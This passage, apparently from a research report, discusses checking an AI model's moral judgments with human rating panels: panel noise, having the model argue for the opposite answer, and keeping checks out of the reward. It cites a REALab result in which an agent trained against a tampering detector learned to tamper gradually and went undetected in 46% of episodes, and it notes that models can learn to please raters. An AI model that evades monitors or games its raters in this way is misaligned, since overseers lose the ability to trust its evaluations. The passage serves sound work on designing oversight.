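Small panels also miss small changes. If 100 people each approve or reject one answer and 60% approve, chance alone can easily shift the approval rate in the next check by up to about 14 percentage points. People's inconsistency in controversial kidney cases is part of this noise. Showing every panel member the same answers would reduce it, as would looking at the trend over several checks.

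Throughout training, a developer could also repeat the trolley study's design, which used arguments for opposite answers. At each check, the model defends the answer it did not give, and a separate group of ordinary raters reads these arguments. Suppose raters approve 80% of the model's real answers and 35% of the opposite ones early in training, but 90% and 80% later. The ratings would then depend far more on the model's skill at arguing than on which answer it defends. A difference that shrinks during training is therefore a warning, but a large difference doesn't prove that the ratings are good, because raters who already favour one side could produce it even if the briefings told them nothing.

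The developer should use such checks to decide when to stop or whether to release a model, and not as part of the reward, because a model trained against a check can learn to evade it. In REALab, a tampering detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. Ye and Benton's expert is used for both checks and rewards, since the feedback collected after an alarm goes into the grader and shapes the next round of rewards. A developer who did this with a moral panel would gradually train the model to please the panel, and would need a second panel for the checks.
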